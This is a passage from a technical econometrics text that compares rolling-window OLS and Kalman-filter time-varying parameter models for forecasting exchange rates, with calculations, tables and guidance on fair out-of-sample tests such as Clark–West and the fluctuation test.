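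The first term is estimation noise. The second is the fundamental's contribution through its average coefficient, which the random walk ignores. The other two come from drift in the coefficient. Drift makes the window average vary, which on its own would raise the model's error, but the average is also informative about the current coefficient, which lowers the error. Drift raises the random walk's error too, because a coefficient that is larger in absolute value means more movement that a no-change forecast misses.

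Suppose that 98 percent of a deviation from the mean survives to the next month (a persistence of 0.98) and that $L = 120$. The window average then has 0.51 times the coefficient's variance, and its covariance with the coefficient is 0.37 times that variance. The net effect is $0.51 - 2\times0.37 = -0.23$, so drift helps the model. If the coefficient's variation accounted for 1 percent of the variance of exchange-rate changes, the ratio of the model's MSFE to the random walk's would fall by about 0.002. With a persistence of 0.90, the variance term and twice the covariance almost exactly cancel.

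More generally, breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change (Rossi, 2022, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*). For example, a fundamental that becomes more volatile can make a model forecast better even if its coefficient stays constant.

Estimation noise is much larger than these drift effects. With constant coefficients and the predictive $R^2$ of 3 percent assumed earlier, the MSFE ratio is roughly $0.97(1 + k/L)$, which falls below one only if the window has more than about 32 months per coefficient. A model with five coefficients therefore needs a window of over thirteen years. The formula somewhat understates the ratio for short windows, where OLS estimation noise is larger than $k/L$.

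Bacchetta and colleagues attribute the Meese–Rogoff result to what they call small-sample estimation bias. The term is slightly misleading, because imprecise estimates raise squared forecast errors even if they are correct on average. The conclusion also depends on the calibration. It is convincing for coefficients that vary moderately around a stable mean, but less so for a coefficient that moves permanently to a new level, because a long window would keep averaging the new level with the old one.

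Two replies in the same volume, Chinn (2010), *Comment*, and Giannone (2010), *Comment on "Can Parameter Instability Explain the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle?"*, draw on work outside the linear rolling regression. Chinn cites Taylor, Peel and Sarno's research on nonlinear mean reversion in real exchange rates, where the speed of adjustment depends on the size of the deviation. In a rolling regression, such a relationship could look like a changing slope. Giannone cites joint work with D'Agostino and Gambetti on macroeconomic forecasting under structural change, which uses a model with drifting coefficients.

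In the chapter, Bacchetta and colleagues tested how rolling OLS performs when coefficients drift, but they did not compare it with a Kalman filter forecast from a drifting-coefficient model. Drift does little harm to a rolling regression, but a method that tracks the drift might still do better. Any gain would be limited, because fundamentals explain so little of the exchange rate and a filter has to estimate the coefficients from the same noisy data.

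## Comparing the two methods for accuracy and stability

A TVP model should forecast better than a rolling window if the coefficient drifts. For random-walk drift, a short calculation shows that even the largest possible advantage is small.

### The most that tracking can gain

With one predictor for which $x_t^2 = 1$, and with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the drift variance is $q = \lambda^2$. The MSFE is then 1 plus the expected squared error of the coefficient estimate.

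Rolling OLS averages $L$ noisy readings of the coefficient. The noise contributes $1/L$ to the squared error. Drift contributes because the readings are out of date. All $L$ readings miss the most recent coefficient shock, $L-1$ of them miss the shock before that, and so on, so the shocks enter the error with weights $L/L$, $(L-1)/L$, down to $1/L$. Adding up the squares gives

$$D_{\text{roll}} = \frac{1}{L} + \frac{q(L+1)(2L+1)}{6L} \approx \frac{1}{L} + \frac{qL}{3} + \frac{q}{2}$$

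This is smallest near

$$L^* = \sqrt{\frac{3}{q}} = \frac{\sqrt3}{\lambda}$$

where it equals about $1.155\lambda + q/2$. The Kalman filter with the correct $q$ has a long-run error variance of about $\lambda + q/2$. The best window's error variance is therefore about 15 percent larger than the filter's, however slow the drift. But both are small next to the regression error, which neither method can forecast.

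| λ | Best window in months | Coefficient error variance, best window | The same, Kalman filter | Reduction in MSFE from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 693 | 0.0029 | 0.0025 | 0.04% |
| 0.005 | 346 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 173 | 0.0116 | 0.0101 | 0.15% |
| 0.02 | 87 | 0.0233 | 0.0202 | 0.30% |
| 0.05 | 35 | 0.0590 | 0.0513 | 0.73% |

Even when parameters drift much faster than anything in Rossi's grid ($\lambda = 0.05$, $q = 0.0025$), knowing the drift variance exactly reduces the MSFE by less than 1 percent. With five uncorrelated predictors, the reductions are about five times as large, or roughly 0.8 percent at $\lambda = 0.01$.

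No realistic test could detect such a gain. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the difference in MSFE would reach two standard errors only after about 860 years of monthly forecasts, or about 170 years with five coefficients.

The improvement over rolling OLS comes entirely from the filter's exponential weights, so exponentially weighted least squares with the same gain would do just as well and would not require a likelihood.

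In short samples the gap can be even smaller. At $\lambda = 0.0025$, the best window is longer than the 300 months a forecaster might have, so the best available window is the full sample. Recursive OLS then has an error variance of 0.0040, compared with 0.0039 for the filter with a diffuse start.

The second column of the table can also be read in reverse, to find the value of $\lambda$ for which a given window is best. A ten-year window is best for $\lambda = 0.0144$, a five-year window for 0.029, and a twenty-year window for 0.0072. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the rolling window as an assumption of local constancy, meaning that the coefficients are constant inside the window and may be anything outside it. Under random-walk drift this assumption is false for every window longer than a month, but it reduces accuracy very little.

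The best window length depends on the type of drift. If a coefficient changes smoothly, the best window grows with the sample, as in the $T^{2/3}$ rule of Inoue and colleagues. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) also assumes smooth change and develops a theory of window choice for predictors that are common factors estimated from many series. If the coefficient instead follows a random walk, the best window stays at $\sqrt3/\lambda$ regardless of sample size.

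### How much error in the drift variance uses up the gain

The filter has this advantage only if the forecaster knows $q$. Suppose the gain is $r$ times its correct value. For slow drift, the error variance is then about

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(r + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

This equals the best window's $2\lambda/\sqrt3$ when $r$ is $\sqrt3$ or $1/\sqrt3$. Since the gain is roughly $\sqrt q$, the advantage over the best window disappears when the drift variance used is three times or one third of its true value.

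With 300 months of data, a diffuse start and a true $\lambda$ of 0.01, the large-sample formula for the likelihood implies that maximum likelihood estimates the drift variance to within a factor of three in only about a quarter of samples. The estimate falls below that range in roughly half of samples, where it is usually zero, and above it in a fifth.

The filter's average error variance is about 0.013 when its error at each estimate of $\lambda$ is weighted by how often that estimate occurs. A ten-year window gives 0.0124 without requiring an estimate of $\lambda$. The average is rough because it treats the estimate of $\lambda$ as unrelated to what the coefficient did in the same sample, but it suggests that estimation error cancels the filter's advantage at this speed of drift. When drift is faster, an estimate of zero increases the forecast error more. If $\lambda = 0.02$, maximum likelihood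 still gives zero in 28 percent of samples, and the resulting recursive OLS forecast has an error variance of 0.044, against 0.025 for the ten-year window.

However, the forecaster doesn't know the best window either. A window $s$ times too long multiplies the main part of the rolling error by $(s + 1/s)/2$, the same penalty as for a gain that is wrong by that factor. If the window is twice as long as it should be, the filter forecasts better as long as its gain is within a factor of 2.5 of the correct value, or its drift variance within a factor of about six. So the filter forecasts better if the forecaster can judge the speed of drift about as well as the window length. A moderate fixed $\lambda$ meets that condition more reliably than an estimate that is often zero.

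### Three meanings of stability

Forecasters often prefer one of the methods because it is "more stable", which can mean that its coefficient estimate moves little from month to month, that its forecast changes little when the forecaster changes a setting, or that its accuracy relative to a rival is steady over time. The two methods rank differently depending on the meaning used.

The table compares a 120-month window with a filter at $\lambda = 0.0144$, each the best setting for its method under the same drift. The error standard deviation is 3 percent, and the predictor is one standard deviation from its mean.

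| | Rolling OLS | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical monthly change in the coefficient estimate | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Error left five years after the coefficient jumps by 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Error left after ten years | 0 | 0.18 |
| Effect on the estimate of a 12-point surprise, at once | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| The same, after five years | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| The same, after ten years | 0 | 0.03 |
| Typical change in the forecast if L or the gain changes by 10 percent | 0.08 | 0.02 |
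| The same, if L doubles or the gain halves | 0.19 | 0.10 |

*The last two rows are in percentage points and assume a constant coefficient.*

### How much the estimate moves

Under slow drift, the rolling estimate moves about 0.82 times as much each month as the filtered one, despite the reputation of rolling estimates for jumpiness. The filter gives the latest month a weight of about $\sqrt3/L$, while the window gives it only $1/L$. The rolling estimate also moves when an old month leaves the window, but its total movement is still smaller than the filter's.

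When a currency rises 12 percentage points more than forecast, this outlier changes the filtered slope by 0.17 and the rolling slope by 0.10. The filtered slope's error then fades, and after about three years it is smaller than the rolling slope's. The rolling slope keeps the full effect for ten years and then loses it in one month.

After a sudden break, the filtered estimate should move far and quickly. It covers half the distance to the new coefficient value in 48 months, while the rolling estimate takes 60. But after exactly ten years, the rolling estimate no longer uses any data from before the break, whereas the filtered estimate still has 18 percent of the distance to go.

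These figures hold $\lambda$ fixed. If the forecaster re-estimates it every month, the slope can also move because the estimate of $\lambda$ changes. Suppose the true $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the estimate switches from zero to 0.01 after 300 months. The slope then typically changes by about 0.17, four or five times its normal monthly movement in the table. A predictive $R^2$ of 3 percent implies forecasts with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so the switch could change a typical forecast by a third. The switch can happen without a large surprise in the latest month because the likelihood is so flat near zero. Re-estimating $\lambda$ once a year limits how often these changes can occur, but not their size.

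A break also affects the estimated variance. If the coefficient jumps by 1 in the middle of a 300-month sample, the likelihood typically peaks at a $\lambda$ slightly above 0.02, even though the coefficient is constant before and after the jump. The higher gain speeds up the adjustment but also makes the estimates noisier for years after it ends.

### How much the forecast depends on the setting

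The filter's forecasts are more stable than those of rolling OLS when the gain or window length is changed. Lengthening a 120-month window to 132 months adds a year of old data at full weight, which typically changes the rolling OLS forecast by 0.08 percentage points. Reducing the filter's gain by the same proportion shifts a little weight from all recent months to all older ones and changes the forecast by only 0.02 percentage points. For larger changes in window length and gain, the rolling OLS forecast moves only about twice as much as the filter's.

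An outlier further widens the gap between rolling OLS slopes estimated with different window lengths. If the 12-point surprise happened 125 months ago, a 132-month window includes it and a 120-month window doesn't, which alone changes the slope by about 0.09. The Kalman filter has no fixed cutoff after which it drops an observation.

Under slow drift or after a recent break, forecasts from different settings diverge further because a longer memory gives more weight to outdated coefficients. Forecasters can take this divergence as a sign that the speed of drift matters for the current forecast. It is harder to interpret with rolling OLS, where it may only reflect unusual months that fall in the longer window but not the shorter one.

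A filter with a chosen $\lambda$ has the advantage. With maximum likelihood, the forecaster also has to choose the starting values, the sample and the treatment of volatility, and any of these choices can move the estimate between zero and a positive value. The forecast can then change far more than if the forecaster had set $\lambda$ directly.

### How steady relative accuracy is

Even if drift is steady and both methods use their ideal settings, their ranking will often reverse by chance. At $\lambda = 0.0144$, the rolling window would have the lower MSFE in about 43 percent of five-year periods and 36 percent of twenty-year periods. A researcher who finds that the TVP model forecast better than the rolling window in the 1990s and worse in the 2000s therefore has no reason to look for an economic explanation.

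Which method does better also depends on how long ago a break or outlier occurred. After a break, the filter has the smaller bias for about seven years, and the rolling window does after that. After an outlier, the filter is worse for three years, then better until the outlier leaves the window, then slightly worse again. A comparison will therefore tend to favour the filter if it starts just after a large break, and the rolling window if it starts eight years later.

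Relative accuracy is even harder to interpret when the variances are re-estimated. While the estimate of $\lambda$ is zero, the TVP model is recursive OLS, so an average over the whole test period may combine the results of two quite different forecasting methods. Researchers can separate these results by recording the estimate of $\lambda$ with each forecast.

### When the coefficient returns to its mean

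All of these calculations assume that the coefficient follows a random walk. In *Variation in the slope coefficient of the Fama regression*, De Koning and Straetmans (1997) applied both methods to exchange rates and found little support for that assumption. They regressed changes in the dollar exchange rates of six currencies on the forward premium, which is the gap between the one-month forward rate and the spot rate and closely follows the interest differential. They used 239 observations at four-week intervals from 1976 to 1995 for each currency except the yen, which had fewer.

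The rolling slopes, from windows of 25, 50 and 100 observations, varied widely. For most currencies they fell until the middle of the sample and then rose, with a sharp drop around the start of 1985. They were also so persistent that in some cases a test could not reject a unit root.

De Koning and Straetmans warn that the persistence of rolling OLS estimates comes from the method itself. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their observations, so even with a constant slope their estimates have a correlation of $1 - 1/L$, where $L$ is the window length. This correlation is 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99 for the paper's three windows. The estimates therefore wander slowly, which looks like random-walk drift whether or not the true slope drifts.

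They then estimated drifting-coefficient models with the Kalman filter and maximum likelihood. Random-walk coefficients did not raise the likelihood significantly above that of a constant-coefficient regression. A slope that returned to a mean did so for most of the currencies, with the yen as the exception. (They published a later study, *Time varying forex market inefficiency*, in 1998.)

Neither result is decisive. With 239 observations, the test would usually miss random-walk drift at a realistic speed. The improvement from mean reversion may come from changing volatility mistaken for drift. De Koning and Straetmans also compared the models in-sample, not by their forecasts.

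Still, a forecaster should know what happens if the TVP model assumes the wrong kind of parameter movement. In *Parameter instability in exchange rate models*, Anyfantakis (2002) uses simulations to compare constant and varying-coefficient models when the true coefficients are either constant or varying, and to examine which assumed structure does the least damage when it is wrong. The thesis also applies the varying-coefficient models to two monetary models of the dollar/euro rate.

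The table shows, for one simple case, how much higher each method's calculated MSFE is than that of a forecaster who knows the slope in every month. In this case, the slope varies around a fixed mean with a persistence of 0.98, so half of any deviation disappears in 34 months.

| Method | Slope variation worth 1% of the error variance | Slope variation worth 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the true mean-reverting model | 0.8% | 2.0% |
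| Filter that assumes a random walk, λ = 0.0144 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Recursive OLS, 300 months | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Rolling OLS, 120 months | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The filter that assumes a random walk does half a percentage point worse than the true model in both columns. But the first row requires the true mean, persistence and variances, and having to estimate them would remove some of that advantage. The random-walk filter still does at least as well as the two simpler methods, and its lead over the rolling window is larger than under random-walk drift at the same settings. When a coefficient tends to return to its mean, data from five to ten years ago contain little information about its current deviation from that mean, yet the window gives them half its weight.

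### Evidence from many economic series

Stock and Watson (1996) made the largest direct comparison, using 76 monthly US series. They forecast each series one month ahead, first from six of its own lags and then with six lags of a second series added, which made 5,700 pairs of series. They estimated the models on data through 1978 and tested them on later data, which for most series ended in 1993.

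For each pair they compared sixteen forecasts, eight with the second series and eight without. Each group included a regression with coefficients fixed at their 1978 values, recursive OLS, rolling OLS with windows of 120 and 240 months, and four TVP models with $\lambda$ set to 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Estimating $\lambda$ for so many equations was not practical at the time, so the results cover tracking the coefficients but not estimating how fast they drift.

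Recursive OLS or fixed coefficients gave the most accurate forecast in 57 percent of pairs, although the stability tests had found instability in most of them. Two-series time-varying parameter models were best in only 10 percent. Among the two-series forecasts, recursive OLS beat each alternative at least 64 percent of the time.

A TVP model that tracked slowly did better than rolling OLS. Among the forecasts from a series' own past, only recursive OLS and the TVP model with $\lambda = 0.005$ beat the fixed-coefficient regression more than half the time, and neither rolling window did. The TVP models with $\lambda = 0.02$ and 0.03 were usually worse than the others.

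Estimation noise explains most of this ranking. A regression on two series has 13 coefficients, so noise alone raises the MSFE by about 11 percent with a 120-month window and 5 percent with a 240-month window. For recursive OLS, the increase falls from about 5 percent at the start of the test period to 3 percent at the end. Under the $\lambda/2$ rule, the long-run increase for a TVP model is nearly 20 percent with $\lambda = 0.03$ and about 3 percent with $\lambda = 0.005$.

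These figures assume that $\lambda$ is a ratio of standard deviations, as in the rest of this comparison. The 1994 version calls it a ratio of variances. If it were, even the slowest setting would be equivalent to a 24-month window, and noise in 13 coefficients would raise the MSFE by almost half. Yet in 99.9 percent of pairs, that model's MSFE was no more than 14.6 percent above that of recursive OLS on the series' own past. A ratio of standard deviations is therefore much more plausible, and the four settings correspond to windows of about 346, 173, 87 and 58 months.

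Stock and Watson also examined how badly each method could fail, which matters to a forecaster who wants insurance against instability. In the most favourable 0.1 percent of pairs, the slowest TVP model with two series had an MSFE at least 40 percent below that of recursive OLS on the series' own past. In the least favourable 0.1 percent, recursive OLS was ahead by at least 12.7 percent. At the 1 percent extremes, among the models with two series, only recursive OLS and the slowest TVP model still came out ahead when the two extremes were compared, and neither rolling window did.

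For their one currency series, a trade-weighted exchange rate, the least adaptive method forecast best in 88 percent of the 75 pairs. It used the exchange rate's own past values, with coefficients that had not been updated since 1978. For real personal income, by contrast, an adaptive method was best in 97 percent of pairs, though this was mostly recursive OLS.

Later comparisons have not found one method to be best overall. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* tests formal models of structural breaks on many important series and finds breaks in the vast majority of cases. Modelling the breaks often improves the forecasts considerably, but no model is consistently best, and simple rolling OLS does well in many cases. *Fundamental structural changes over time and predictability of exchange rates*, a simulation study, recommends regressions on moving blocks of data,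 mainly as an improvement on regressions with constant coefficients.

The choice of window can matter as much as the method. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) forecast US inflation with windows from 60 to 360 months, starting in 1988, and found that 120 to 240 months worked well. By the conversion above, those windows suit $\lambda$ between about 0.007 and 0.014. However, inflation is far more persistent than exchange-rate changes, so its best window may not be the best for a currency.

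## Running a fair out-of-sample test

A fair out-of-sample test uses only the information that existed at each forecast date. A time-varying parameter (TVP) model needs more care than rolling OLS because its variances and starting values also come from the data.

### The procedure

Suppose the data are monthly and run from January 1990 to December 2025.

1. Fix the forecast origins, the dates from which the model forecasts. If the first estimation sample ends in December 2004, it has $R = 180$ months, and one-month forecasts from then until November 2025 give $P = 252$ errors. Twelve-month forecasts give 241, of which only 21 do not overlap. An earlier start provides more forecasts but worse early estimates, so the researcher should settle the date before seeing any results.
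2. Collect the data that existed at each origin. At the end of December, a forecaster knows that day's exchange rate and interest rates, but usually only November's inflation and the third quarter's output.
3. Re-estimate everything at each origin: the variances, the OLS coefficients, the means and standard deviations that scale the predictors, and any starting values from a training sample. Updating the variances once a year is acceptable if the researcher fixes that schedule in advance.
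4. Run the filter up to the origin and multiply the latest filtered coefficients by the current predictors. For a twelve-month forecast, the newest pair that the filter may use starts twelve months before the origin.
5. Store the forecast, the outcome and the estimate of $\lambda$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for recursive OLS and for rolling OLS with windows of, say, 60, 120 and 180 months, and add the errors of the random walk without drift.

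Comparing the TVP model with the random walk tests whether the fundamentals help, and comparing it with recursive OLS tests whether letting the coefficients move helps. If the TVP model beats the random walk but loses to recursive OLS, the result doesn't support letting the coefficients move. The random walk should have no drift term because estimating one from 120 months of data would raise its MSFE by about 0.8 percent and make it easier to beat.

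The test should use end-of-month exchange rates. Changes in monthly averages have a correlation of about 0.25 with the previous month's change, even if the daily rate is a random walk. A regression on the last change would then beat the no-change forecast by about 6 percent, although nobody could have traded on that correlation.

Two checks catch most programming errors. The researcher can delete all data after some forecast origin and rerun the program, which should reproduce that origin's forecast exactly. The researcher can also replace the exchange rate with simulated random walks. A model that uses only past data should forecast these series less accurately, on average, than the no-change forecast, so a model that is more accurate on average is using future data.

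### Where later information leaks in

Smoothed coefficients are the most damaging leak because they are estimated using the outcome the model is supposed to forecast. With smoothed coefficients, the earlier model with five irrelevant predictors and $\lambda = 0.05$ would appear to beat the random walk by almost a fifth, although its real out-of-sample forecasts were worse than the random walk's.

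Estimating the variances on the full sample is a subtler leak, because later data affect the forecasts only through the gain. This usually favours the TVP model, since a longer sample produces fewer false estimates of zero. If the true $\lambda$ is 0.02, maximum likelihood with a diffuse start estimates zero in roughly 43 percent of 180-month samples and 18 percent of 432-month samples. The leak can also hurt the TVP model, for example if a crisis near the end of the data raises the estimated gain for all earlier years.

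Priors cause the same problem when the researcher tries several scales and keeps the one that forecast best. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.01 avoids this if the researcher chose the value from theory or other data.

The remaining leaks favour any model with fundamentals over the random walk, so they distort the comparison between a TVP model and rolling OLS much less. A common example is a two-sided filter, which estimates trend output from data before and after each date. The 2008 recession lowers the estimated trend for 2007, so output in 2007 looks further above trend than it did at the time. The researcher should re-estimate the trend at every forecast origin. Rossi's 2013 survey lists detrending, filtering and seasonal adjustment among the choices that can change the results substantially and may explain why studies disagree.

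Statistical agencies revise output and money figures for years as they gain new sources and change definitions. Rossi, in the survey of forecasting under instability, recommends real-time vintages, which record each series as it stood at each date. Such data exist for the United States and the euro area. Revised data usually make the model look more accurate, because they contain information that nobody had when the forecast was made. But if traders respond to the first release, revised figures may obscure a real relationship. According to Rossi's 2013 survey, revisions matter more for monetary fundamentals than for Taylor-rule fundamentals. They are not a concern for interest differentials.

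Using realized future fundamentals, as Meese and Rogoff did, generally favours the model as well, which made their negative result stronger.

### Three tests

A lower MSFE may be luck, so researchers test the difference. Let $e_{0,t}$ and $e_{1,t}$ be the errors of the benchmark and the model in forecasting month $t$, and let $\hat y_{0,t}$ and $\hat y_{1,t}$ be their forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test uses the average difference in squared errors:

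$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/P}}, \qquad d_t = e_{0,t}^2 - e_{1,t}^2$$

Here $\hat V$ is the variance of $d_t$. For a horizon of $h$ months, it must also include twice the autocovariances up to lag $h-1$, because the forecast periods overlap. A large positive value of the test statistic favours the model.

The random walk is nested in the regression, which becomes a random walk when all its coefficients are zero. In that case, estimation noise makes the model's expected MSFE higher than the random walk's, so the test is biased against the model. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless. A Diebold–Mariano test that should have rejected in 10 percent of samples typically rejected in less than 1 percent.

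Their remedy adds back the squared difference between the two forecasts, which measures the noise:

$$f_t = e_{0,t}^2 - \left[e_{1,t}^2 - (\hat y_{0,t} - \hat y_{1,t})^2\right]$$

The researcher divides the average of $f_t$ by its standard error and rejects the benchmark at the 5 percent level if the result exceeds 1.645. In the same simulations, the adjusted test rejected in about 8 percent of samples at the nominal 10 percent level. It also detects useful predictors more often than Diebold–Mariano. In a simulation with 120 months of initial data, 360 recursive forecasts and a weak but real predictor, the adjusted test rejected 19 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Diebold–Mariano.

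Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, proposed the ENC-NEW test. A benchmark encompasses a model if the model's forecast adds no useful information to it. The statistic is

$$\text{ENC-NEW} = P\,\frac{\sum e_{0,t}(e_{0,t} - e_{1,t})}{\sum e_{1,t}^2}$$

Its critical values depend on $P/R$ and on the number of extra predictors. For recursive forecasts with one extra predictor, the 5 percent critical value is 0.52 when $P/R = 0.1$ and 1.58 when $P/R = 1$. With four extra predictors and $P/R = 1$, it is 3.01. The test was the most powerful one Clark and McCracken compared. In one setting with 100 estimation periods and 40 forecasts, it detected a useful predictor in 73 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a Diebold–Mariano test with corrected critical values.

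Against the random walk without drift, the formulas become much simpler. The benchmark forecast is zero, so with $\hat y_t$ for the model's forecast

$$d_t = 2y_t\hat y_t - \hat y_t^2, \qquad f_t = 2y_t\hat y_t$$

and the sum in the numerator of ENC-NEW is half the sum of $f_t$. The Clark–West test therefore asks only whether forecasts and outcomes tend to move in the same direction, with more weight on large movements.

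### A worked example

The table shows eight one-month forecasts, in percent. The squared difference between the forecasts is the model's forecast squared.

| Month | Outcome | Model's forecast | Squared error, random walk | Squared error, model | Squared difference between forecasts | Clark–West f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
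| 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | | | 2.25 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 3.25 |

The model's MSFE is 56 percent higher than the random walk's, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is −0.86. But the average of $f_t$ is 3.25 with a standard error of 1.25, so the Clark–West statistic is 2.6 and favours the model. ENC-NEW is $8 \times 13/28 = 3.7$, also far above its critical value for a short test period. (Eight forecasts are too few for any of these tests in practice.)

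The tests give different results because the forecasts usually have the right sign but are too large. Halving every forecast would reduce the model's MSFE to 1.75, below the random walk's. The Clark–West statistic would still be 2.6, because multiplying all the forecasts by the same number multiplies both the average of $f_t$ and its standard error by that number. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the forecasts are a sensible size.

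The same conflict can occur in real data. Clark and West forecast US output growth with and without an index of economic activity. In rolling regressions, the larger model had an MSFE of 3.93, compared with 3.89 for the smaller model, but the adjusted statistic was 2.07.

A forecaster who has to use one of the two forecasts as it stands should look at the MSFE and the Diebold–Mariano test. A significant Clark–West or ENC-NEW result with a higher MSFE means the fundamentals contain information, but the coefficient estimates are too imprecise to exploit it. The forecaster could then shrink the forecasts towards zero, drop some predictors or lower the gain. Any such change needs testing on new data, because the results from the old test period suggested it. If no test rejects, the random walk is the better choice. Clark makes the same point in *Clark-McCracken test*, a discussion on Estima's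 user forum, where he says that if the smaller model is true, it should also forecast better in a finite sample.

A failure to reject may reflect a short test period. Suppose the true predictive $R^2$ is 3 percent and the model uses a 120-month window. For an 80 percent chance of rejecting at the 5 percent level, the Clark–West test needs about 22 years of monthly forecasts if the model has one coefficient, and about 41 years if it has five.

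### Which tests cover a TVP model?

The theory behind ENC-NEW does not cover coefficients from a Kalman filter with estimated variances. Clark and McCracken's proofs require OLS and one-step forecasts. The tables also assume a fixed number of extra parameters whose estimates become more precise as data accumulate, whereas a filter with a positive gain keeps adding noise to its estimates. Rossi (2005) applied both ENC-NEW and Diebold–Mariano to Kalman filter forecasts. This is reasonable by analogy, but the significance levels are only approximate.

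The Clark–West test also assumes least squares. Even for least squares, Clark and West have no formal proof that normal critical values work in general, and rely on tabulated distributions and simulations. The test is easier to justify when the benchmark is the random walk without drift. If exchange-rate changes are unpredictable, the product of next month's change and a forecast made this month averages zero, whether the forecast comes from OLS, maximum likelihood or any other method. The normal approximation should then be good for a rolling window or a filter with a fixed gain, but it is less certain for a TVP model whose estimate of $\lambda$ switches between zero and positive values. This argument doesn't apply when the benchmark is recursive OLS.

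*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) provides the theory that best fits a TVP model. It compares whole forecasting methods, including the estimator and the amount of data used, and allows any estimator. A Diebold–Mariano statistic with normal critical values then tests whether the two methods are equally accurate in practice, including the effect of estimation noise. The theory requires the estimation sample to have a maximum length, which rules out recursive estimation. A forecaster could meet this condition by running the filter and maximizing the likelihood on only the latest 180 months, but more of the variance estimates would then be zero.

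Long-horizon forecasts need separate treatment because tests can reject a true benchmark too often. In Clark and West's simulations of twelve-step forecasts, with 120 months of estimation data and a 120-month test period, the nominal 10 percent test rejected a true benchmark in 19 percent of samples. A bootstrap reduced the rejection rate to 11 percent.

Simulation also provides critical values for a TVP model. The researcher multiplies each month's actual exchange-rate change by 1 or −1 at random, which removes predictability and keeps the calm and turbulent periods in place. The researcher must also rebuild predictors that contain the exchange rate, such as the purchasing-power-parity gap, from the artificial series. The researcher then runs the complete procedure, including maximum likelihood estimation at each scheduled date, on a thousand such series and uses the 95th percentile of the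 test statistic as the critical value. If the variances are updated annually, this takes about 21,000 likelihood searches, which is feasible with a single $\lambda$.

### When accuracy comes and goes

A model that beats the random walk for ten years and loses by as much for the next ten has an average advantage of zero. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that when relative accuracy changes over time, the Diebold–Mariano test almost never rejects a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy in large samples, and can have less power to detect a real difference.

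Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, developed the fluctuation test for this situation. It computes a Diebold–Mariano statistic over a moving block of $m$ forecasts:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_d\sqrt m}\sum_{j \in \text{block } t} d_j$$

where $\hat\sigma_d^2$ is the long-run variance of $d_t$. The researcher plots $F_t$ and compares its largest value with a critical value that depends on $m/P$. As with the QLR test, this critical value is higher than the usual one. Krueger's R function for the test supplies it for blocks of 10 to 90 percent of the test period.

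Rossi states that one version of the test applies directly to TVP forecasts if certain technical conditions hold, such as the squared-error differences having no unit root. The test can detect temporary differences in forecast accuracy that are not visible in the average. For example, interest parity forecast the pound better than the random walk in the mid-1980s, but not later.

The test has little power over short blocks. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points for the forecasts and 3 for exchange-rate changes. Over a 60-month block, the model's MSFE must then be about 9 percent below the random walk's to reach even the ordinary two-sided critical value of 1.96. A model with an $R^2$ of 3 percent would achieve a gap that large only by luck.

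The fluctuation test suits gradual changes in relative accuracy. For a single large switch, Giacomini and Rossi propose a one-time reversal test, which also estimates the date of the switch. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) suggests applying standard structural-break tests to $d_t$ instead.

Knowing that accuracy varied in the past helps a forecaster only if the next good period is predictable. Giacomini and White's conditional test checks whether variables known at the forecast origin, such as the latest value of $d_t$, predict which method will do better next. If they do, the forecaster can regress $d_t$ on those variables and use the method that the regression predicts will do better.

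When the benchmark is a random walk, a rejection in the conditional test may only mean that the model is adding noise. The two forecasts have equal expected accuracy every month only if they are identical or the expected exchange-rate change lies exactly halfway between them. If the exchange rate is truly unpredictable, any nonzero model forecast violates this condition. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, study the condition in detail.

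### Many currencies, horizons and predictors

Ten currencies, four horizons and five predictors make 200 tests. If nothing is predictable and each test has a 5 percent false-positive rate, about ten will look significant.

These false positives also tend to come in groups. If a study tests ten exchange rates against the dollar, a model that happened to predict one large fall in the dollar may appear to work for most of them. Success with six of the ten is therefore much weaker evidence than six independent successes.

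The best protection against false positives from running many tests is to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which for 200 one-sided tests raises the critical value from 1.645 to 3.48. This is too strict when the tests are highly correlated. *Reality Checks and Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) develops a bootstrap for comparing many models with one nested benchmark. The sign-switching simulation above can serve the same purpose for a TVP model if the researcher switches the signs for all currencies together in each month, which preserves their correlations, and records the largest statistic across all combinations. Searching over window lengths adds more comparisons, which Inoue and Rossi's window-robust tests can account for.

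### What a credible report states

- The first and last forecast origins, the horizon, the number of forecasts and whether they overlap.
- The source and vintage of each series, its publication delay, and how the researcher detrended it at each origin.
- How often the researcher re-estimated the variances, how the filter started, and in what share of origins the estimate of $\lambda$ was zero.
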